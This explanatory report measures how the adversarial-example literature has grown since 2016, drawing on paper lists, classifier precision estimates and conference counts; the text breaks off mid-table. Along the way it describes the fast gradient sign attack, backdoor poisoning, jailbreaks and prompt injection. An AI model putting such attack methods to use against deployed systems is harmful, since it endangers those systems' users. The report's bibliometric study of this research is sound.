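# The growth of the research literature on adversarial examples since 2016

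## What is an adversarial example, and which papers count as being about one?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a trained machine learning model makes a mistake on it. In the best-known case, an image classifier, which is a program trained on labeled pictures to name what a picture shows, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. After someone adds a faint pattern of noise, the classifier labels the photograph "gibbon", although the two versions look the same to a person. Some researchers study such inputs because attackers could use them against spam filters, malware detectors or cars. Others study them because they reveal differences between machine and human vision.

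The number of papers on adversarial examples grew from a handful a year before 2016 to several a day in 2026. Measuring that growth requires deciding which papers count, and the panda example doesn't help much with the difficult cases.

### The definition in numbers

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version. Take a natural input x with the true label y, a model f, and a measure D of the distance between two inputs. A changed input x′ is an adversarial example if

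D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y,

where ε is a small budget. The assumption is that so small a change cannot alter what the picture really shows, so a wrong answer must be the model's fault. For images, researchers often take D to be the largest change to any single number in the picture, written ‖x′ − x‖∞. A digital picture usually stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every one of those numbers by up to eight steps: a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, a shift of about 3% of the range.

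Shifts of that size can do harm because their effects add up across many input numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed this for a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers there are. A 224-by-224-pixel color picture holds 150,528 numbers. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, shifting each number by 8/255 in this way moves the sum by about 47, whereas random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

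Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that they were close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to change each input number to raise the loss, and the method changes every number by the full budget in that direction. In the panda picture ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63 to 69% on ImageNet, a large standard set of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 steps, so the size of the budget had little effect on the error rate within that range.

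Some researchers don't require the change to the input to be small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and defined an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make the model err. The author of a malicious program, for example, needs the altered file to run and get past the detector, but doesn't need it to resemble the original. Carlini and colleagues also drop the requirement of a small change for malware. They note a smaller disagreement over whether the model must have classified the original input correctly.

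### Evasion and poisoning, attack and defense

In an evasion attack, the model is already trained and the attacker can change only its inputs. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. Backdoor attacks are commonly a form of poisoning in which the attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger, such as a small sticker. The trained model then behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger. Carlini (2018), in a reading list for newcomers, equates adversarial examples with evasion attacks, and Carlini and colleagues place backdoors outside the scope of defenses against adversarial examples.

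The term is also used more loosely. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), applies it in the abstract to perturbations crafted "either at training or at test time", although the body of the article keeps evasion and poisoning separate. A search for "adversarial examples" will therefore return some papers on poisoning.

Papers can also be divided into attack papers and defense papers. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, gives a workable rule for this. A paper is an attack paper if its main contribution is to identify, demonstrate, improve or evaluate a way of exploiting a weakness, and a defense paper if its main contribution is to prevent, detect, mitigate or certify against one. Zhang classes surveys, benchmarks, datasets and papers in which neither side dominates as "other" and leaves them out of the analysis.

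Applying the rule takes judgment. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a new attack and explained why it works. They also used adversarial training, which is training a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this cut a network's error on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In one of their networks, it also lowered the error on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, a benefit unrelated to attacks.

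Other papers use adversarial examples only as a tool. Waseda University in Tokyo keeps an automatically updated list of adversarial example papers, and its entries for August 2026 include one on testing global optimization methods with adversarial attacks. Judging by its title, the attacks serve only as hard test problems. Another paper on the list uses adversarial perturbations to protect photographs from face-swapping software. Zhang classifies similar techniques, which defeat facial recognition, as attack research because the method is offensive, although the person using it may be protecting their own privacy. A count can legitimately include papers that use adversarial examples as a tool. Lorenz, who keeps the list *Adversarial Examples (Related Work)* by hand, accepts any paper that focuses on adversarial examples or makes extensive use of them.

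### From spam filters to 2016

Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004. Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. In 2005 spammers began putting their messages in attached images. Filter makers responded with software that read the text in the images, and spammers then added noise to the images. By 2007 researchers had a taxonomy of attacks at training time and at test time, and had held a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

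Two papers from 2013 applied the idea to the methods in use today. In one of them, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues treated evasion as an optimization problem. Their attack starts from a malicious file and follows the slope of the classifier's score towards "legitimate", staying within a fixed distance of the original. It worked against neural networks and support vector machines (an older kind of classifier) that screened PDF files for malware, where an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove any.

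In December of that year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest perturbation r that would make an image classifier give x + r a label they chose. For every network and every sample they tried, they found one that was hard to see. The network AlexNet, for example, labeled a series of altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Many of the examples also fooled other networks.

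Searching for an adversarial example took a lot of computation until the fast gradient sign method appeared in December 2014. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that this method needs only one step of backpropagation, the computation routinely used to train networks. From October 2016, researchers could run the attack with a single command instead of programming it themselves, using the shared software described in the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016).

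New attacks and defenses then appeared quickly. Lorenz (2024) lists one common attack method each for 2014 and 2015, two each for the next three years and seven for 2019. Of the thirteen from 2016 to 2019, five are variants of the fast gradient sign method and have its initials in their names. Many of the defenses were later broken, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven of them. By July 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had cited 70 papers in one sentence as a "torrent" of work that equated resistance to restricted perturbations with security. Papers from this period are still the standard references. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) names ten attack and defense papers to introduce the subject, and nine of them date from 2016 to 2018.

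This report starts in 2016 rather than 2013 because the literature began to grow at about that time. In Zhang's yearly counts, attack and defense papers both stay low until about 2015, and attack papers begin to outnumber defense papers around 2016. In December 2017, Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers from the preceding two years on arXiv, the server where researchers in the field post papers before or alongside formal publication. *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (Carlini, 2022) calls 2016 "exactly the right time" for its author to have entered the field, because enough was known to write clear papers, many easy ideas were still untried, and deep learning had made the topic fashionable. Even so, reviewers at a security conference rejected his paper, which later became one of the most cited in computer security, and one of them told him to send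 it to a machine learning venue.

The date is less certain than a single year suggests. Zhang's series contains only papers cited by 16 later SoK ("systematization of knowledge") papers, the security conferences' form of survey, so it shows what surveyors chose to cite rather than everything that appeared. Vocabulary also partly explains the flat line before 2014, since a search for "adversarial examples" will miss papers that predate the term, including much of the spam filter work. Carlini concedes that his own paper made the field look as if it had begun in 2014. Dates also depend on whether one uses posting or publication. Lorenz puts the fast gradient sign method in 2015, though the paper was posted in December 2014, and a count by arXiv date would file the 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues under 2017. Such shifts hardly show over a decade, but they can move a turning point by a year.

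### How a count is made

Every count rests on a corpus, the set of papers counted, and on an inclusion rule that decides what enters it. Two fractions describe how well the rule works. Precision is the fraction of listed papers that belong on the list; recall is the fraction of the papers that belong which the list actually contains. Together they connect the length of a list to the number a reader wants to know:

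true number = listed number × precision ÷ recall.

A list of 1,000 papers with 90% precision and 75% recall contains 900 of the 1,200 relevant papers. If precision and recall stay the same from year to year, the list gives the right growth rate even though its total is wrong. If either changes, the growth rate can be wrong too. For example, if researchers adopt new terms for the same kind of attack, recall falls and the list understates growth.

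A cumulative total can keep rising while yearly or monthly output falls. Waseda University's list gained 226 papers in August 2026, for a total of 2,806 since September 2025. Papers do not leave the list, so that total can only rise. If a field produces 100, 200, 200 and then 100 papers in successive years, its output halves in the last year, but its cumulative total still climbs from 500 to 600. A raw count is also a poor measure of a field's weight within research as a whole. If a topic grows from 100 papers to 300 while all of science on the same server grows from 10,000 to 30,000, the topic's output triples but its share stays at 1%.

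The inclusion rule can matter more than any of this, as three titles from the August 2026 entries show. "A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks" concerns jailbreaks, inputs that make a language model produce output its developer trained it to refuse. "Diversity Matters: Distributional Feature Coverage Sample Selection for Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks" is about choosing which training samples to poison. "REPLICANT: Learning Policies for Evading and Hardening Malware Detectors" belongs to the oldest line of work in the field. The table shows the result of applying five rules to these papers, based on their titles alone except where Waseda University's classifier supplies a score. That classifier compares a paper's words with those of an earlier hand-kept list, and the university shows every paper that scores 40% or more.

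| Inclusion rule | Jailbreak paper | Backdoor paper | Malware paper | Papers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title contains "adversarial" | no | no | no | 0 |
| Small, bounded change to the input of a finished model | no | no | no | 0 |
| Any input designed to make a finished model fail | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Waseda University's score, 40% or more | yes (77%) | yes (80%) | yes (99%) | 3 |
| Waseda University's score, 90% or more | no | no | yes | 1 |

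There is precedent for a broad definition. *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019) opens by stating that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples and treats its own attacks as an instance of that vulnerability. A personal bibliography may be broader still. The online reading list *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018), which its author has kept updating, includes a 2023 paper on attacking aligned language models and another on poisoning graph data.

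Raising the cutoff to 90% would reduce the count for August 2026 from 226 papers to 40. Those 40 would still include some that are not about evasion, such as a backdoor paper that scores 96%, a paper on defending federated learning against poisoning at 94% and one on preventing model theft at 90%.

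## How fast has the number of papers grown since 2016?

In his August 2019 talk *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini put the number of papers in the field at over 1,000, with more than one new paper a day. His list of papers had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025. An automatic successor at Waseda University added 2,806 in a little under a year, or about eight a day. These figures imply that the daily number of new papers rose about eightfold in seven years, but the real increase was probably smaller because Carlini's 2019 figures are minimums and the successor includes papers that he would have removed.

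### Carlini's list, 2019 to 2025

Carlini put his list online in 2019. Unlike his reading list for newcomers, it doesn't select papers by quality. A paper qualifies if it is on arXiv and either focuses on adversarial examples or uses them extensively. Lorenz later adopted the rule about content for his own list. He says that some of his judgment calls may be inconsistent and that he can't promise he found every paper.

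On both lists, software sorts the papers first. A bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs in a text, ignoring word order, and uses these counts to estimate the probability that a paper is about adversarial examples. New papers go onto the list automatically with that probability beside them, and the list's owner later removes the irrelevant ones. Lorenz does this about twice a week. He describes his classifier as simple but well calibrated, which means that about 70% of the papers with a score of 70% should be relevant.

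The manual review improves precision, except among the newest entries. It barely improves recall, because the reviewer never sees papers that the classifier scores too low.

Other public lists can't be used to measure how many papers Carlini missed, because they are based on his. Trustworthy-AI-Group includes his entries up to 1 September 2023 in its list and asks readers to report missing papers, according to SourcePulse's summary of the project, *Adversarial_Examples_Papers by Trustworthy-AI-Group*. Waseda University trained its classifier on Carlini's entries. Lorenz has considered adding papers from the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which would bring in a second source. Until someone adds papers from other sources on a large scale, agreement among the lists is weak evidence that any of them is complete.

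The available totals are few, and they don't all cover the same thing.

| Date | Papers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | more than 150 | Biggio and Roli's count of arXiv papers from the preceding two years |
| August 2019 | more than 1,000 | Carlini's figure for the whole field |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | Carlini's list at its last update |
| 1 September 2026 | 16,503 | Carlini's list plus the 2,806 papers on its successor |

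The first two figures are worded as lower bounds, and they are loose. In a note last updated in late November 2019, Carlini still referred to "all 1000+ adversarial example papers", although at more than one a day the total must have risen by at least a hundred since his August talk. The figure of 13,697 is probably also a lower bound on the number of relevant papers, because Carlini removed irrelevant entries by hand but had no comparable way to find papers that his classifier missed or that never appeared on arXiv. The last figure isn't a lower bound in the same sense, since the 2,806 newer papers include some irrelevant ones.

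### The successor at Waseda University

The university announced its continuation in Waseda University's *New pages*, together with a second list on the security of robots, drones and self-driving cars. Software collects new papers from arXiv every week, and a classifier scores them. The classifier resembles Carlini's in ignoring word order, but it gives more weight to unusual words. The weighting scheme, TF-IDF ("term frequency, inverse document frequency"), in its basic form multiplies the number of times a word occurs in a text by

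log(N / n),

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. If "perturbation" occurs in one text out of a hundred, each use of it counts for ln 100, or about 4.6. If "model" occurs in half of them, each use counts for only ln 2, or about 0.7.

The second step is logistic regression. The program multiplies each of these word values by a coefficient that it learned from the training papers, adds up the results together with a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability:

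p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A small difference in wording can decide whether a paper is counted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the constant is −5 and that a paper gains 3 points for "adversarial", 2.5 for "perturbation" and 1 for "robustness". A paper with all three words has a z of 1.5 and scores 82%. Without "perturbation", it would have a z of −1 and score 27%, below the list's cutoff of 40%.

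The monthly totals on Waseda University's list, in its version of 1 September 2026, are as follows.

| Month | Papers with a score of 40% or more |
|---|---|
| September 2025 (from the 15th) | 39 |
| October 2025 | 289 |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | 907 (about 227 a month) |
| March 2026 | 248 |
| April 2026 | 241 |
| May 2026 | 341 |
| June 2026 | 295 |
| July 2026 | 220 |
| August 2026 | 226 |
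| Total | 2,806 |

The monthly counts vary too much to show a trend within the year. The average was 239 papers a month from October to February and 262 from March to August, but the difference comes from May and June alone. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes submissions in May, which may explain part of that peak. August's count could still rise a little if the next weekly update adds papers from the last days of the month.

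The September figure looks too low. Thirty-nine papers in sixteen days is 2.4 a day, against 9.3 a day in October, and only two of the 39 score 90% or more. The software may have started collecting later in the month than the stated date, or it may have skipped papers that Carlini already had. If it started late, roughly a hundred papers may be missing from both lists, which would be less than 1% of the combined total but would make the average for the year slightly too low. The list grew by about 252 papers a month over the eleven complete months, or about 243 a month with September included.

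### Doubling times

A doubling time expresses the growth between two totals in a single number. If a total rises from N₁ to N₂ in t months, its doubling time is

T = t · ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁).

The total grew by a factor of at most 13.7 in the 73 months from August 2019 to September 2025, which gives a doubling time of about 19 months. The table uses the same formula for the periods before and after.

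| Period | Totals | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 to August 2019 | 150 to 1,000 | 20 | about 7 months |
| August 2019 to September 2025 | 1,000 to 13,697 | 73 | about 19 months |
| September 2025 to September 2026 | 13,697 to 16,503 | 11.5 | about 43 months |

The first row is the least certain, because both of its totals are minimums and Biggio and Roli counted only two years of papers. In the second row, only the starting total is a minimum, so 19 months is the shortest doubling time that the figures allow. If Carlini knew of 1,500 papers in August 2019 instead of 1,000, the doubling time was 23 months. The third row combines two lists with different criteria for including papers. Even with generous allowances for these uncertainties, the total took much longer to double at the end of the period than at the beginning.

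The doubling time of a total lengthens even when papers appear at a constant rate, since 250 papers a month are a large addition to a list of 1,000 and a small one to a list of 13,697. The slowdown therefore doesn't by itself mean that fewer papers appeared, but it does mean that the 19-month doubling time shouldn't be projected forward. A total of N papers that doubles every T months grows by N · ln 2 / T papers a month. This gives 36 a month for August 2019, which fits Carlini's "over a paper a day" well. For September 2025 it gives about 490 a month, roughly twice what Waseda University's classifier found then, so the list's growth fell below its exponential path at some point between those dates.

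The number of new papers per month is easier to interpret. It rose from more than 30 in 2019 (more than one a day) to an average of about 240 in 2025–26. If it rose eightfold between August 2019 and March 2026, the middle of the Waseda period, it doubled every 26 months. Here too the starting figure is a minimum. If the 2019 rate was actually two papers a day, the monthly number rose fourfold and took a little over three years to double.

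Carlini's list gained at most 12,697 papers in those 73 months, an average of about 174 a month. If the number of new papers a month had risen in a straight line from 30 to 240, the average would have been 135, and the list would have ended about 2,800 papers shorter. Most of the rise must therefore have come in the earlier part of the period, unless Waseda University's classifier now misses many papers that Carlini would have found.

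### How many of the listed papers belong there?

Waseda University reports that its classifier has an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998 on papers it was not trained on. This means it gives a randomly chosen relevant paper a higher score than a randomly chosen irrelevant one 99.8% of the time.

This sounds like near-perfect precision, but the AUC takes no account of how rare relevant papers are. Suppose that 15,000 papers arrive in a month and that 200 of them are relevant. Suppose also that on a suitable scale the scores of relevant and irrelevant papers form two bell curves of equal width, with their centers d standard deviations apart. Then

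AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and an AUC of 0.998 makes d about 4.07. That distance fixes how many relevant papers the classifier catches for any given rate of false alarms. All three rows of the next table describe the same classifier, with the same AUC, at different cutoffs.

| Irrelevant papers let through | Relevant papers caught | Papers listed | Of these, relevant | Precision |
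|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 340 | 192 | 56% |
| 0.2% | 88% | 207 | 177 | 86% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 182 | 167 | 92% |

These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. A cutoff that wrongly includes 1% of the 14,800 irrelevant papers would add 148 papers to the list, almost as many as the relevant ones, and the list would overstate the month's true output by 70%. At the strictest of the three cutoffs, the list would understate it by 9%.

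Another limitation of the test is that it treats Carlini's list as the truth. If his classifier missed a relevant paper, that paper isn't on the list, and the AUC doesn't count it as an error when a later program misses it too. A high AUC shows that the program reproduces Carlini's selection, including any gaps in it.

We can estimate precision more directly from the scores on the list. If the classifier is well calibrated, about six out of ten papers with a score of 60% should be relevant. Adding up the scores of all the papers in a month then gives the expected number of relevant papers. The result for August 2026 is as follows.

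| Score | Papers | Expected relevant | Expected irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 80–89% | 37 | 31 | 6 |
| 70–79% | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| 60–69% | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 50–59% | 42 | 23 | 19 |
| 40–49% | 55 | 24 | 31 |
| Total | 226 | 152 | 74 |

On this estimate, about two-thirds of the August papers belong on the list. The largest group is 55 papers that the classifier gives less than a 50% chance of being relevant. The list includes them because the university set the cutoff below 50%. That is reasonable for readers who would rather skip a few irrelevant titles than miss a relevant one, but it makes it harder to count the relevant papers.

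The estimate depends on the classifier's calibration, which may be poor because classifiers often learn from samples in which relevant papers are far more common than in the daily stream from arXiv. If the university had trained its classifier on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant papers, a score of 40% would mean a real probability of less than 1% in the example above, where only one paper in 75 is relevant.

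The titles make so large an error unlikely. Fourteen of the August papers score 40 or 41%. Four of them fit the broad definition of an adversarial example as any input designed to make a finished model fail:

- Two papers deal with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read.
- One proposes a defense against jailbreaks.
- One extends randomized smoothing, a method of certifying that small changes to an input won't change a model's answer.

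Two more are debatable. One removes the hidden watermarks that identify AI-generated images, and the other perturbs traffic scenes to train safer self-driving cars. The remaining eight don't fit. They include a game theory paper on how to divide defensive resources, a method for erasing concepts from image generators, and "AdvFD: Boosting Visual Generation via Adversarial Fréchet Distance Loss". In that last title, "adversarial" appears to refer to training an image generator against a second network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones. Between 29% and 43% of the fourteen papers belong, depending on whether the two debatable ones are counted. That is close to the share we would expect from the scores. Fourteen titles are a small sample, though, and reading the full texts might change some of these judgments.

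Some papers with higher scores are also doubtful. "Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection" scores 73%, although its title describes using a model to detect ordinary attacks on websites, not an attack on a model. A paper on detecting attacks on power systems with quantum machine learning scores 67%, and one on Spectre, a flaw in computer processors, scores 46%. All three share vocabulary with the relevant literature, and a program that ignores word order has trouble distinguishing attacks on machine learning from attacks that machine learning detects.

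Carlini would have deleted such papers within days, but the Waseda list keeps them. For example, "ResNet: Enabling Deep Convolutional Neural Networks through Residual Learning", a title about a standard type of image classifier, entered the list with a score of 44% in October 2025 and was still there eleven months later.

If the same proportion of papers were relevant all year as in August, about 1,900 of the 2,806 papers would be relevant. That is about 160 a month, slightly below the monthly average of 174 in Carlini's list between 2019 and 2025. The increase since 2019 would be about fivefold instead of eightfold, and the combined total would take 62 months to double instead of 43.

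This correction probably goes too far. August had an unusually small share of high-scoring papers, so precision was likely higher in the other months. The correction also removes false positives without adding the relevant papers that scored below 40%, and there may be many of those. The number of papers per band rises from 25 to 42 to 55 as scores fall from the sixties to the forties, and nothing suggests that it drops just below the cutoff. If the next band down held another 55 papers and a third of them were relevant, the list would be missing about 18 relevant papers a month from that band alone.

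The classifier may also be missing a growing share of relevant papers. In October 2025, 82 papers scored 90% or more. In March, April, June and July 2026 the number was between 51 and 70, and in August it was 40. Between October and August, the number of these high scorers fell by half, while the total at the 40% cutoff fell by only 22%. Researchers may have written fewer papers of the kind that make up Carlini's list, or they may have described similar work in words that were rare before September 2025, when the training data ends. In the second case, recall will keep falling until someone retrains the classifier. Given these uncertainties, "five to eight times the rate of 2019" is a better summary than any single multiple, though both ends of the range would be lower if the 2019 rate was well above one paper a day.

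### A count almost three times as large

Figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, suggest that about 32,800 to 33,500 English-language articles appeared from 2019 to 2024 on a topic it calls adversarial machine learning. This estimate comes from dividing each country's number of articles by its share of the world total. China's 8,984 articles are listed as 27%, a rounded share that could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5%, so the total could be anything from 32,700 to 33,900. The range is 32,800 to 34,700 using the United States' figures and 30,800 to 33,500 using India's. The estimate is the overlap of these three ranges.

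The Observatory's corpus contains about 33,000 articles. This is a lower bound on the number of articles on the topic as the Observatory defines it, because the corpus excludes articles in other languages. Some articles also lack information about their authors' countries, and if the Observatory left these out when it calculated the shares, the total is higher still.

Carlini's list has 13,697 entries, but it covers a longer period than the Observatory's count. Perhaps 11,000 to 12,000 of those entries are from the Observatory's six years, 2019 to 2024, so the Observatory's count is almost three times as large.

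Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Adversarial machine learning normally includes poisoning, the theft of models and attacks that extract private training data, while Carlini counts only papers in which adversarial examples play a large part. The Observatory's topic also seems to extend well into engineering, since the State Grid Corporation of China, an electricity company, is among the ten companies with the most articles.

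The sources also differ. Carlini searched only arXiv, so his list leaves out papers that engineers publish in journals and conference proceedings without posting a preprint, as many do. Neither difference has to be very large to explain the gap. If the broader topic contained one and a half times as many papers and only half of all papers were on arXiv, the Observatory would find three times as many as Carlini.

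The two sources also disagree about the rate of growth. The Observatory reports that output between 2019 and 2024 rose by 105% in China and 395% in India and fell by 9% in the United States. If each country's output changed linearly, the three countries' combined output rose by about 80%, from about 2,260 articles in 2019 to about 4,040 in 2024, counting joint papers once for each country. At that rate, output doubles in roughly six years. On Carlini's list, by contrast, the average monthly rate between 2019 and 2025 was almost six times the "one a day" of August 2019.

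Incomplete records for 2024 and Carlini's loose minimum for 2019 might account for some of the difference. A change in posting habits could account for more. If the share of authors who post their papers on arXiv rose from 30% to 60%, the number of papers on Carlini's list would double even with no increase in research. The arXiv lists don't show how much of the growth came from such a change. The Observatory's broader corpus is less affected by it, although its slower growth may partly reflect topics other than adversarial examples. The "five to eight times" figure counts only papers posted on arXiv, so research output probably grew more slowly than that.

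## What share of research do these papers make up, and who writes them?

Machine learning research grew several times over between 2019 and 2026, so a five- to eightfold rise in adversarial example papers doesn't necessarily mean that they took up a larger share of the field. Their share probably rose somewhat until the early 2020s and has fallen somewhat since. At the leading security conferences, about one paper in eighteen dealt with attacks on machine learning or defenses against them, a much larger share than in AI research generally. Researchers in China write more adversarial example papers than researchers in any other country.

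### Did the subject outgrow machine learning?

The most direct test would be to divide the number of papers added to Carlini's list each year by the number of arXiv submissions in machine learning and computer vision that year. This would also partly correct for changes in posting habits, because if all machine learning researchers posted more preprints, both numbers would rise. But the few dated totals for Carlini's list are too far apart to calculate yearly shares.

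Conference papers offer a rougher comparison. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, counts the papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. The number rose about 4.5-fold, from 2,701 in 2019 to 12,249 in 2025. Acceptance rates stayed between 20 and 30%, so most of that growth came from an increase in submissions.

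Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) report in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that over 3,000 papers on attacks and defenses had appeared on arXiv since their first survey, which covered work up to the beginning of 2018. This total gives a data point between Carlini's figures for 2019 and 2025. If it is comparable with Carlini's figures and describes the middle of 2021, the rates are as follows.

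| Period | New papers a year on the lists | Papers a year at the three conferences | List papers per 100 conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 365 or more | 2,701 | 14 or more |
| August 2019 to mid-2021 | about 1,100 | 4,172 (average of 2020 and 2021) | about 26 |
| Mid-2021 to September 2025 | about 2,500 | 8,193 (average of 2022 to 2025) | about 31 |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | about 3,000 | 12,249 (2025) | about 25 |

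The last column compares the subject's growth with that of the three conferences. It isn't a share, since most of the papers on the lists never appeared at these conferences. On these figures, the subject grew faster than the conferences until about 2021, roughly kept pace for some time, and then fell behind.

The evidence for the early rise is weaker than the evidence for the later fall. If two papers a day appeared in 2019 instead of one, the first row would be 27, and the ratio would hardly have changed before 2021. Even without the 2021 total, August 2019 to September 2025 averages about 30 list papers per 100 conference papers, more than in the year that followed. Removing the irrelevant papers from Waseda University's list would widen the gap, since about 160 relevant papers a month would lower the last row to 16. The growth of the conferences would widen it further, since ICLR and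 ICML alone accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, almost as many as all three conferences accepted in 2025.

The fall may look larger than it was if the classifier at Waseda University missed relevant papers that Carlini would have found, or if the conferences grew faster than machine learning research in general. But the Emerging Technology Observatory's figures also suggest a fall. They imply growth of roughly 80% for the three largest countries between 2019 and 2024, while the number of papers at the three conferences more than tripled.

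The subject's share of machine learning research rose most clearly before 2019. Biggio and Roli's count implies about 75 papers a year in 2016 and 2017, and by 2019 the annual number was at least 365. Machine learning as a whole would have had to grow fivefold in under three years to keep that share from rising. In their fastest three years since then, from 2022 to 2025, the three conferences grew only about 2.5-fold.

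### Is it less than 1% of AI research?

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) describes adversarial machine learning as a fast-growing field that "by some counts" makes up less than 1% of all academic AI research. The report came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Stanford University and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University.

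Musser and colleagues cite Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) as the source of the 1% figure. That study covers robustness, which includes adversarial examples, as well as interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers) and reward learning (teaching a system what people want). The figure is too broad because the last two areas have little to do with attacks. It may also be too narrow, since Musser and colleagues warn in an endnote to their 2023 report that the analysis may have missed some security topics, such as attacks that extract confidential data.

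Whether these papers make up less than 1% of AI research depends largely on how the field is defined. The Observatory found about 33,000 articles on adversarial machine learning from 2019 to 2024. They would be less than 1% only if researchers published more than 3.3 million AI articles in those six years, or 550,000 a year, which is probably well above the real number. Carlini's narrower list contains perhaps 11,000 to 12,000 papers from the same years. Those would be less than 1% if researchers published about 200,000 AI papers a year, which is much easier to believe.

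Adversarial machine learning has more than half as many articles as AI safety, though the two topics probably overlap. The Observatory's companion page, *AI safety*, lists 11,829 articles from the United States for 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the world total. This and the figures for other countries imply a total of 55,000 to 57,500 articles on AI safety. The Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* describes the field as fast-growing but still "a drop in the bucket" of AI research overall.

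### Machine learning and vision conferences

The share is easier to measure at a conference, where the proceedings give an exact total. Finding the relevant papers is harder. For the leading vision and machine learning venues, Akhtar and colleagues selected papers with "adversarial", "attack" or "defense" in the title and kept those that dealt directly with adversarial examples. They found more such papers each year.

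Checking the contents keeps precision high, but the search misses relevant papers whose titles contain none of the three words. Waseda University's classifier gives 40 papers from August 2026 a score of 90% or more. Of these, 31 have one of the three words in the title, counting "adversarially" and plurals. A title search would miss the other nine, almost a quarter of the total, including "Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models" and the malware paper REPLICANT, which both describe evasion. The share missed may have been smaller in 2021, when the vocabulary was more uniform.

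The LessWrong post covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which has not yet taken place. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to decide whether it was about AI safety, then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields. It put 298 papers, or 0.5% of all the papers, under adversarial robustness, 286 under red-teaming (testing a model by attacking it) and 199 under safeguards. Together, the three subfields make up 1.4% of all the papers.

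Even the larger figure, 0.5%, is best read as a minimum, because it leaves out much of the literature on adversarial examples. The model's AI safety category covers the most advanced systems and the risk that they pursue the wrong goals, while reliability has a separate category. A paper about fooling an ordinary image classifier could easily be counted under reliability instead of safety. The 2019 results suggest that many were, since the model found only nine safety papers of any kind that year, while more than one paper a day on adversarial examples was appearing on arXiv.

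In the same data, AI safety papers rose from 1.0% of accepted papers in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. The "less than 1%" that Musser and colleagues took from a study of AI safety is therefore out of date, at least for these conferences. The increase doesn't show what happened to the share of papers on adversarial examples.

### Security conferences

The most careful count by venue comes from computer security. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the 2019 to 2021 proceedings of the field's four leading conferences (ACM CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy). They collected the papers from sessions on machine learning and scanned the titles and abstracts of the rest, which gave 131 candidates. Two of the researchers then read each paper independently and compared their answers to twelve questions about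 it.

They dropped 43 candidates. Some were about federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without sharing their data. Others dealt with secure or efficient computation but didn't consider an attack on the model. Still others discussed the subject at a high level without proposing an attack or defense. That left 88 papers.

| Year | Papers in the proceedings | Candidates | Papers in the review | Share of the proceedings |
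|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 435 | 30 | 23 | 5.3% |
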